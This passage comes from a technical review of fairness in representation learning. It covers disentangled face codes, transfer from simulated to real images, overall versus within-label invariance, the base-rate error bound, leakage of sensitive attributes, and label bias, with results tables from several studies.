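On CelebA, no model learned a disentangled representation, and every model scored zero on single-neuron classification. Meo and colleagues call the DCI and unfairness values "unrealistic". They attribute the difficulty to the length of the codes, which had 48 slots instead of the ten used for the other datasets, because separating factors and measuring the separation are both hard in many dimensions.

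They don't explain what made the unfairness values implausible, but the score is a poor fit for these labels. CelebA's attributes are correlated, so even a perfect classifier would score above 0. Rare attributes, on the other hand, lower the score. Suppose a classifier predicts "wears glasses" for 10% of one group, 4% of another, and 5% of people overall. The groups' distances from the overall rate are 0.05 and 0.01, which average to an unfairness score of only 0.03, although the prediction is two and a half times as common in the first group.

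A small neural network predicted CelebA's attributes well from all of the codes, and Meo and colleagues suggest that the number of slots matters most for this task. A downstream classifier can therefore work well on a face code in which no factor has its own slot, but the 2019 argument gives no protection against unfairness in that case.

Meo and colleagues ask whether diversity could serve as a proxy for disentanglement on complex images, since measuring diversity requires no factor labels. In their own experiments, however, raising α made the images more diverse but lowered DCI on every dataset except Cars3D, so choosing the most diverse model would often have meant choosing one of the least disentangled.

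### Learning from simulation, testing on photographs

Another approach is to train an encoder to separate the factors in simulated images, where every factor is known, and then apply it to photographs. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* tested this in 2019 with 270 models trained on the three versions of MPI3D. Encoders trained on renderings separated the factors poorly in the photographs, even when the renderings looked almost identical to the photographs.

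Settings transferred from renderings to photographs better than encoders did. The method and penalty strength that worked best on the realistic renderings beat a random choice on the photographs 72% of the time, and those that worked best on the crude renderings did so 78% of the time. A team could therefore tune settings in simulation and then train on real images. For faces, however, this would require a simulation with the same factors as the photographs, and nobody has a complete list of those factors.

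*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) uses a dataset in which a robot finger pushes a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the angles of the finger's three joints and the cube's colour, rotation and position along two axes. Some combinations are impossible because the finger can't pass through the cube or the floor, so the factors are partly correlated. The dataset has one million simulated images and 1,809 labelled photographs of the real setup.

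The team trained 1,080 β-VAEs, half on single images and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. The small networks from the earlier benchmarks failed to capture all seven factors, so the researchers built much deeper ones. The models trained on single images stayed entangled, but 29% of those trained on pairs separated the factors almost completely, with DCI scores above 0.99.

The researchers then trained predictors on the codes of simulated images and tested them under three kinds of change:

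| Test images | Has the encoder seen such images? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|
| cube colours new to the predictor | yes | strong for boosted trees, mild for neural networks |
| cube colours new to the encoder as well | no | weaker, but still present for boosted trees |
| photographs of the real robot | no | minor at best |

The paper's abstract calls disentanglement a good predictor of performance on unfamiliar data, but this is true mainly in the first case. The difference between trees and neural networks also fits the earlier argument that encoding each factor in its own dimension helps some classifiers more than others.

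Adding noise to the training images improved predictions on the photographs more than disentanglement did. With noise, the predictors located the real cube with an average error below 5% of its range of positions along each axis. Errors for other factors varied widely. Dittadi and colleagues measured prediction error but did not measure fairness.

Their simulation closely copied the real scene. In *Transferring disentangled representations*, Dapueto, Noceti and Odone (2024) tried a harder case, in which the training and target images have little in common. They trained Ada-GVAE on datasets such as Color-dSprites, which contains flat coloured shapes, and applied the encoders to photographs of objects. One target dataset shows 100 objects on a turntable, with rotations and changes of scale added by computer. The other shows 51 household objects against varying backgrounds, with unlabelled factors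 such as lighting.

To see whether a factor still had its own slot, they trained boosted trees twice, once on the whole code and once only on the slot that best represented the factor. They repeated this after fine-tuning the encoder on the photographs without labels. The table shows average accuracy in percent for 20 encoders trained on Color-dSprites.

| Photographs | Factor | Whole code | Best slot | Whole code, fine-tuned | Best slot, fine-tuned |
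|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turntable | object | 23.3 | 13.4 | 44.2 | 13.5 |
| Turntable | scale | 38.6 | 33.2 | 46.2 | 30.0 |
| Turntable | rotation in the image plane | 34.6 | 11.5 | 47.8 | 13.4 |
| Turntable | 3D pose | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Household | object category | 86.4 | 36.7 | 88.9 | 38.3 |
| Household | camera elevation | 63.7 | 48.6 | 65.0 | 47.8 |
| Household | 3D pose | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

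Scale transferred best, since one slot predicted it almost as well as the whole code did before fine-tuning. Pose predictions were at chance level on both sets, as might be expected from an encoder trained on flat shapes. The whole code predicted object category far better than any single slot, so the information had survived the transfer but was no longer separated into its own slot. Fine-tuning mostly improved predictions from the whole code.

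Disentanglement scores were also lower on photographs. An encoder trained on plain dSprites had a DCI score of 0.43 on Color-dSprites, another drawn dataset, while the encoders in the table scored about 0.10 on the turntable photographs and 0.08 on the household objects. Training on photographs instead of drawings didn't help, since encoders trained on the turntable images did about as well on the household objects as those trained on Color-dSprites.

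Dapueto and colleagues conclude that factors transfer better when they look similar in both datasets, and that hidden factors weaken the transfer. They didn't measure fairness. Their conclusion is discouraging for social attributes because no simple drawing contains anything that resembles gender or age.

### Diffusion models on faces

Recent work has largely replaced the VAE's decoder with a diffusion model, which produces much sharper faces. In Jun and colleagues' method, an encoder turns an image into a set of units, each a vector of 32 numbers. A diffusion model then reconstructs the image from noise, guided by the units. During training, the method groups the values of each unit into clusters and moves each value slightly towards the centre of its cluster, so that the values for "red" and "blue", for example, are clearly separated. It also randomly blocks some of the connections that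 would let the diffusion model rely on the noisy image instead of the units.

On CelebA, this method reached a TAD of 0.954, compared with 0.638 for the best earlier diffusion method and 0.088 for β-VAE. The gain over other diffusion models is large, but the comparison with β-VAE is misleading because Yeats and colleagues had reported up to 0.351 for β-VAE on the same dataset, about four times higher. *Denoising Multi-Beta VAE* (2025) also gives 0.088 as its β-VAE baseline, with the same standard deviation, so the figure was probably copied from paper to paper.

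The clusters may not suit every sensitive attribute. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that their method is limited for continuous attributes, and age and skin tone are both continuous.

*Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (Chi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a related type of generator that moves noise towards an image along a smooth path. The method divides this movement among the factors and penalises overlap, so different factors tend to control different regions of the image. This makes sense for a cube in front of a wall, but it seems less suitable for gender or age, which affect the whole face and share every region with other factors.

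Video also provides information without labels, because a person's identity stays the same from frame to frame while pose and expression change. *Learning All-in-One Face Analysis Model from Unlabeled Video* (2026) uses one encoder for identity, whose output is averaged over the frames, and another for everything that changes. If the separation worked, a classifier for facial expressions could use only the second code, which should reveal little about gender or ethnicity. This would benefit fairness without requiring sensitive labels. But video, like pairs of photographs of one person, can't separate gender or ethnicity from the other permanent features of a face.

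Independence is a questionable goal for video too. *DiffSDA* (2025) separates constant from changing features in videos of people talking. Its generated videos were closer to real ones when the model generated the two sets of features jointly (a distance of 65.2) than when it generated them independently (75.0). This suggests that how a person moves depends partly on who the person is.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a test of whether a classifier built on one of these newer face codes treats groups equally when the encoder was trained without sensitive labels. Methods that train with such labels, including *CAD-VAE*, do report group fairness on CelebA. The closest label-free comparison is in an older paper, *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, which included a β-VAE on CelebA, but removing a sensitive attribute from the β-VAE's code required labels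 after training. The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run, since CelebA's gender labels could be used only for evaluation.

Work on fairness in diffusion models mostly concerns the generated images. *Debiasing Diffusion Model* (2025) aims to reduce bias in image generation without predefined sensitive attributes. *Debias Anything* (2026) steers batches of generated images towards chosen proportions, such as equal numbers of men and women. It needs no labelled images because it defines the attribute with a pair of text prompts, using a pretrained model that links images and language. But someone still has to name the attribute, and we can't tell from a balanced set of generated faces whether a classifier makes mistakes equally often for men and women.

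## Whether removing sensitive information makes predictions fair

If an encoder separates the sensitive information perfectly and its users delete that part of the code, the effect on fairness depends on what "separate" means. The rest of the code can be independent of the sensitive attribute across all people, or only among people with the same true label. A good code can meet both conditions on the shape datasets, but usually not on data about people.

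### Two kinds of invariance

Let z be the code that remains after the deletion, s the sensitive attribute and y the true label. Overall invariance means that z has the same distribution in every group:

p(z | s) = p(z) for every s.

Invariance within each true label, or within-label invariance for short, compares only people who share a label:

p(z | y, s) = p(z | y) for every y and s.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues connect each condition to a fairness criterion in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (September 2026). A classifier computes its prediction from z alone, so it approves exactly the people whose codes fall in some fixed region. Under overall invariance, every group has the same share of its codes in that region, so approval rates are equal across groups, which is demographic parity. The second proof applies the same reasoning separately to people who would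 repay a loan and people who would default. The true positive rate (the approval rate among repayers) and the false positive rate (the approval rate among defaulters) are then each equal across groups, which is equalized odds.

Both guarantees hold for any classifier and threshold that do not depend on s. A single decision rule does not require such broad guarantees. For example, a bank can equalise its approval rates at one cut-off even if the codes differ between groups.

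A useful code can't have both kinds of invariance when base rates differ. If π_s is the share of group s with a positive label, then

p(z | s) = π_s p(z | y = 1, s) + (1 − π_s) p(z | y = 0, s).

Under within-label invariance, the two distributions on the right are the same for every group, and only their weights differ. The overall distributions therefore differ between groups, unless positive and negative examples have the same distribution of codes, which would make z useless for predicting y.

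The ideal target slot from the argument for disentanglement has within-label invariance and, on Shapes3D, overall invariance. If cubes became more common in front of red walls, the slot would keep within-label invariance but lose overall invariance. Parikh and colleagues prove this for any fixed encoder, as long as the distribution of features for each combination of label and group stays the same. They also trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal base rates. With overall invariance, the parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19, while with within-label invariance, the equalized odds gap stayed low, moving from 0.05 to 0.03.

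For the same reason, a probe's success at predicting group membership from a code does not prove that the code contains anything beyond the true label. Suppose the two groups are equally large, 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay, and the code contains only the true label. Guessing "A" for every repayer and "B" for every defaulter is then right 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

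### The price of equal approval rates

As explained earlier, a group's error rate limits how far its predictions can differ from its true labels, so its approval rate is within one error rate of its base rate. Zhao and Gordon use this to bound the cost of demographic parity. If both groups have the same approval rate r, their error rates e_A and e_B satisfy

e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − r| + |r − π_B| ≥ |π_A − π_B|.

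So the two error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates, whatever the encoder and the classifier.

With base rates of 60% and 30%, the sum is at least 30 percentage points. The table shows the best a bank could do if it approved 45% of each group and knew exactly who would repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would repay | 60 | 30 |
| Approved | 45 | 45 |
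| Approved repayers | 45 | 30 |
| Approved defaulters | 0 | 15 |
| Error rate | 15% | 15% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 100% |
| False positive rate | 0% | 21% |

The bank refuses one in four group A applicants who would repay and none of those in group B, so it violates equalized odds. Approval also predicts repayment less reliably in group B, where only two thirds of approved applicants repay, than in group A, where all of them do.

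Any common approval rate between 30% and 60% gives the same minimum sum of the two groups' error rates, but the choice of rate changes how the errors are split between the groups. At 60%, the bank could make no mistakes in group A and be wrong about 30% of group B. If group B were a tenth of all applicants, the overall error rate would be only 3%, which is why Zhao and Gordon warn that average accuracy can hide a large error in a minority. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* points out that at least one group's error rate must be at least half the difference in base rates, which is 15% here.

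Under approximate parity, where the approval rates may differ by up to Δ, the minimum total error falls to |π_A − π_B| − Δ. In the loan example, allowing a gap of 10 points lowers it from 30 points to 20.

The bound matters most for classifiers that would otherwise be very accurate. In the Adult census data used by Zhao and Gordon, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women have high incomes, so the minimum total error under parity is 19.7 points. Their ordinary network was already above that minimum, at 27.5 points. They then trained the network against an adversary trained to predict gender from the network's last hidden layer. At a moderate setting, the parity gap fell from 18.9 to 3.2 points, while total error rose by only 2 points, to 29.5. The strongest setting narrowed the gap by another 0.4 points but raised total error by another 6.5, to 36.0.

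In the shape benchmarks, π_A − π_B is zero for every target and sensitive attribute, so the bound has no effect and the conflict does not arise.

### Testing both kinds on real data

Parikh and colleagues compared the two kinds of invariance on five tables of data about people and two diagnoses from the CheXpert chest X-rays. They varied the tables' base rates in four ways, from equalizing them to removing 75% of the positive examples in the group that had fewer. For the X-rays, they used the original data and a version with half of the images of women with the disease removed. The experiments took 1,800 training runs on the tables and 60 on the X-rays.

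They made the codes invariant with normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that can reshape one distribution into another. They then used separate classifiers to try to recover the sensitive attribute. The next table covers the case where they removed half of the positive examples from the group with the lower base rate. Each cell lists the results for an ordinary model, overall invariance and within-label invariance, in that order.

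| Dataset and sensitive attribute | AUC for the target | Parity gap | Equalized odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 0.89 / 0.79 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.04 / 0.17 | 0.28 / 0.40 / 0.08 |
| Dutch census, sex | 0.90 / 0.71 / 0.89 | 0.30 / 0.01 / 0.27 | 0.05 / 0.31 / 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime, share of Black residents | 0.85 / 0.67 / 0.85 | 0.43 / 0.05 / 0.40 | 0.20 / 0.28 / 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit, sex | 0.75 / 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.07 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.08 / 0.14 / 0.01 |
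| COMPAS, race | 0.71 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 0.21 / 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.11 / 0.04 |
| X-rays, edema, sex | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.83 | 0.15 / 0.01 / 0.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, cardiomegaly, sex | 0.85 / 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.13 / 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.09 / 0.05 / 0.01 |

Overall invariance nearly closed the parity gap on all five tables, as expected from the proof, but it widened the equalized odds gap on four of them. The clearest case is the Dutch census, where overall invariance raised the equalized odds gap from the ordinary model's 0.05 to 0.31 and greatly reduced accuracy.

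The Adult result depends on the cut-off. The table uses one chosen on validation data to balance the two types of error. At a cut-off of 0.5, overall invariance lowers the equalized odds gap on Adult from 0.39 to 0.06, mainly because the classifier then predicts hardly any high incomes. The Dutch census is the only dataset where overall invariance widened the gap at both cut-offs.

On the X-rays, overall invariance halved the equalized odds gap and lowered AUC by only 0.01, so it does not always worsen equalized odds. But it made the risk estimates less accurate for each group. After images were removed, 20.5% of the women's test images and 30.9% of the men's showed edema. The ordinary model's average estimates were close to these rates. With overall invariance, the averages were about 27% for women and 28% for men, so a doctor who relied on them would overestimate the risk for women and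 underestimate it for men.

None of the codes was perfectly invariant. The best probes recovered sex from the X-ray codes with an AUC of 0.60 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance, so the experiments test only approximate invariance.

### What within-label invariance costs

Within-label invariance looks much better in the table. It kept AUC within 0.03 of the ordinary model and lowered the equalized odds gap on every dataset except Communities and Crime, where one group had fewer than 80 test examples with a given label.

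The results for the tabular datasets are uncertain, however, because they don't match the individual runs listed in the paper's appendix. For Adult, the three runs with within-label invariance have equalized odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, compared with 0.08 in the main results. For COMPAS, the runs have gaps of 0.12, compared with 0.04 in the main results. If the appendix figures are correct, the method's predictions on Adult are less fair than the ordinary model's. The X-ray results have no such discrepancy.

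Even where it works, this kind of invariance distorts risk estimates. On edema, the average estimate was 5.0 points too high for women and 2.3 points too low for men. These errors were smaller than with overall invariance but larger than the ordinary model's. They follow from unequal base rates. If a score is equally common among sick men and sick women, and among healthy men and healthy women, it must correspond to a higher risk in the group where the disease is more common.

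It can also hide real differences between people with the same label. Suppose men with a disease usually see a doctor late and have severe symptoms, while women come earlier with mild ones. To give sick men and sick women the same distribution of codes, the encoder has to give some women with mild symptoms the same codes as men with severe symptoms, so the same code no longer means the same severity. Parikh and colleagues add that error rates may become equal because predictions get worse for the group that had better ones, without improving for the other group.

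A model that ignores a person's group gives the same output when the group changes and everything else stays fixed. Its average predictions can still differ between groups, because the groups may differ in relevant ways. An invariant code instead forces these averages to match, which can require the encoder to treat similar patients differently.

### When fair codes can improve predictions

Some researchers remove sensitive information to make diagnoses more accurate for disadvantaged groups, rather than to equalise rates across groups. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) argues that this can't work when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

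They divide an image's features into those caused by the disease and those caused by group membership. In photographs of skin lesions, for example, the lesion is a disease feature and the surrounding skin tone is a group feature. They define a dataset as unbiased if the group features add no information about the label once the disease features are known.

A fair code should be effective, meaning it removes group information that an ordinary model would have encoded, and harmless, meaning it keeps everything in the image that helps predict the label. A well-trained ordinary model encodes group features only when they help predict the label, so a fair code can be effective only if the training data are biased. Removing those features is harmless only if the test data are unbiased. A fair code can therefore be both effective and harmless only when the training and test data differ. *A Primer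 on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) restates this result.

The proof overlooks the case where the disease features completely determine the label and base rates differ between groups. Group features then add nothing to the prediction, so the dataset counts as unbiased. But the disease features themselves carry some information about the group, so an ordinary model still encodes group information. The conclusion holds in this case too because, by the base-rate bound, no code can be both independent of the group and free of errors.

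Jones and colleagues distinguish three sources of bias and created each one artificially in medical images. They altered half of the positive examples in one group, then tested the models on unaltered data:

| Source of bias | How they created it |
|---|---|
| Presentation: the disease looks different in one group | made the images less sharp |
| Prevalence: the disease is rarer in one group | dropped the images |
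| Annotation: doctors label one group differently | changed the labels to negative |

Across 660 training runs on X-rays, skin images and photographs of the retina, fair codes never clearly improved accuracy when the training and test data matched. When the data differed, fair codes helped the disadvantaged group only for the first source of bias, and only if group membership was easy to recognise from the image. If it was hard to recognise, fair codes made predictions worse for both groups, probably because disease and group features overlap and the method removes both.

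This argument doesn't contradict the shape benchmarks. By this definition Shapes3D is unbiased, and the unfair predictions that Locatello and colleagues measured came from imperfect encoders and from classifiers with limited data. The proof excludes such models by assumption. Jones and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that fair codes might help when a model has too little training data, but they doubt that this matters for large models trained on large datasets.

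### Sensitive information in supposedly fair codes

Everything so far assumes that the sensitive information has really been removed. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues, 2024) tested this assumption for eight methods on six datasets, with about 225,000 model fits. It used automated machine learning, which searches through many kinds of classifier and their settings, instead of one or two standard probes. This search added another 110,000 fits.

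They expected many methods to fail, for a mathematical reason. If a network's layers are deterministic and one-to-one, two different inputs never receive the same code. Nothing is lost between input and code, so

I(z; s) = I(x; s).

Training can make the sensitive attribute harder to find but can't remove it. This limit doesn't apply to networks that add random noise, round their values coarsely, or use functions that map different inputs to the same output. It also doesn't rule out removing the attribute by deleting slots from a disentangled code, because images that differ only in those slots have the same remaining code.

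The experiments mostly agreed with the theory. For methods with random or coarsely rounded codes, recovery of the sensitive attribute fell to near chance at strong settings, but for the deterministic methods it stayed well above chance at many or all settings. One deterministic method, trained against an adversary, made fair predictions on COMPAS even though its code still revealed the sensitive attribute. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a weak final classifier can explain such cases. If the label and the group are correlated, a classifier that predicts the label badly will also treat the groups more alike.

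Parikh and colleagues found a similar problem with a common adversarial method. On the edema X-rays, its equalized odds gap was only 0.03, but a probe recovered sex with an AUC of 0.95. In a separate trial of 51 configurations, a nonlinear probe recovered sensitive information from some codes when a linear probe could not. A constant output passed the probe test because it contained no information.

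Leaks matter most when one organisation prepares a code and others build on it. A trusted regulator can handle the sensitive data and give users only the cleaned code, which Cerrato and colleagues see as the one advantage unique to fair representations. The Flexibly Fair VAE is also meant to allow this. But a classifier that someone else trains on the code may make unfair predictions even if the regulator's own classifier makes fair ones.

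### When the recorded labels are biased

The base-rate bound counts errors against the recorded labels, which may be wrong. In the loan example, suppose 45 people in each group would really repay, but the records wrongly list 15 defaulters in group A as repayers and 15 repayers in group B as defaulters. This produces the recorded rates of 60% and 30%. A bank that approved exactly the right 45 people in each group would make no mistakes, but its error rate measured against the records would be 15% in both groups.

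The main case for demographic parity is that the recorded labels may be biased. *Tuning Fairness by Balancing Target Labels* (2018) explains that enforcing parity amounts to treating the training labels as incorrect. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) calls parity "non-conservative" because it often forces a change in the status quo. Equalized odds, by contrast, treats the recorded labels as correct, so a classifier that perfectly reproduces biased hiring decisions will satisfy it.

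*ABCFair* (2024) provides some evidence from a school performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels. Among models trained on the biased labels, the fairer ones were less accurate when tested on biased labels but more accurate when tested on unbiased labels. Methods with the best trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the biased labels did worse on the unbiased ones. This is a single dataset, and few others have both kinds of labels.

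Unequal base rates alone don't prove that labels are biased, but *How to be fair?* (2024) gives a way to test whether label bias could explain them. If the bias changes labels at a fixed rate within each group, the true base rate of group s must lie between

1 − p(y = 0 | s) / max_x p(y = 0 | x, s) and p(y = 1 | s) / max_x p(y = 1 | x, s).

The maximum is over kinds of applicant x. Suppose that in the records, 30% of group B repay overall and 60% of its most reliable applicants do. Group B's true repayment rate could then be as high as 0.30 / 0.60 = 50%. If 40% of group A default overall and 80% of its least reliable applicants do, group A's true repayment rate could be as low as 1 − 0.40 / 0.80 = 50%, so the two true rates could be equal. But if some kind of applicant in group B always repays in the records, group B's upper limit is 30%, which is below group A's lower limit of 50%, and this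 kind of bias can't account for the difference.

Parity still has a weakness when labels are biased. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (2019) quotes an objection by Hardt and colleagues (2016) that a firm could satisfy parity while accepting qualified applicants from one group and random people from another. An invariant code equalises the acceptance rates, but if the labels for group B are poor, it can't identify which 45 people in that group would repay.

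*On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) treats the choice of fairness criterion as a moral question as well as a statistical one, since the criteria conflict and somebody has to pick one or find a compromise. One compromise is conditional demographic parity, which requires equal rates only among people who match on chosen variables, such as qualifications. The case for some form of parity is strong in hiring, where past decisions may reflect prejudice, but much weaker for a disease that a reliable test has confirmed and that really is more common in one group.

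### Partial removal and shortcuts

Weak or incomplete removal can work better than complete removal. Parikh and colleagues ran their X-ray experiments at three strengths of invariance, from 0.05 to 0.95. The table shows the equalized odds gaps.

| Diagnosis | Type of invariance | None | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edema | overall | 0.102 | 0.088 | 0.019 | 0.048 |
| Edema | within-label | 0.102 | 0.094 | 0.042 | 0.016 |
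| Cardiomegaly | overall | 0.092 | 0.070 | 0.010 | 0.051 |
| Cardiomegaly | within-label | 0.092 | 0.091 | 0.022 | 0.014 |

At medium strength, overall invariance came about as close to equalized odds as the strongest within-label invariance did, with nearly the same AUC. The ordinary model probably flagged the disease too readily in one sex, which moderate removal corrected and stronger removal overcorrected to reach parity. These results suggest that moderate overall invariance can be a reasonable choice for X-rays, although the paper concludes that there is no reason to prefer overall invariance to within-label invariance. Each average comes from only three runs, so the small differences between the best settings may be due to chance.

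Parikh and colleagues suspect that many earlier methods succeeded for a similar reason. They suspect that these methods didn't remove the sensitive information completely, but that trying to remove it acted as regularisation, a mild constraint that discourages a model from relying on accidental patterns.

These methods aim to prevent a real danger, which is that a model may take a shortcut by using signs of group membership in place of signs of the disease, and then fail for patients who don't fit the usual pattern. Probes recovered sex from the ordinary X-ray codes with an AUC of 0.98, even among patients with the same diagnosis. If the codes contained only the edema label, the AUC would be about 0.55, so most of the information about sex doesn't come from differences in how common the disease is in each sex.

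Much less information about sex reached the predictions. Among patients with the same diagnosis, the ordinary model's risk score predicted sex with an AUC of about 0.61 for edema and 0.60 for cardiomegaly. Strong within-label invariance lowered both figures to about 0.51. Parikh and colleagues therefore recommend keeping only as much demographic information as accurate and fair predictions require, rather than removing all of it.
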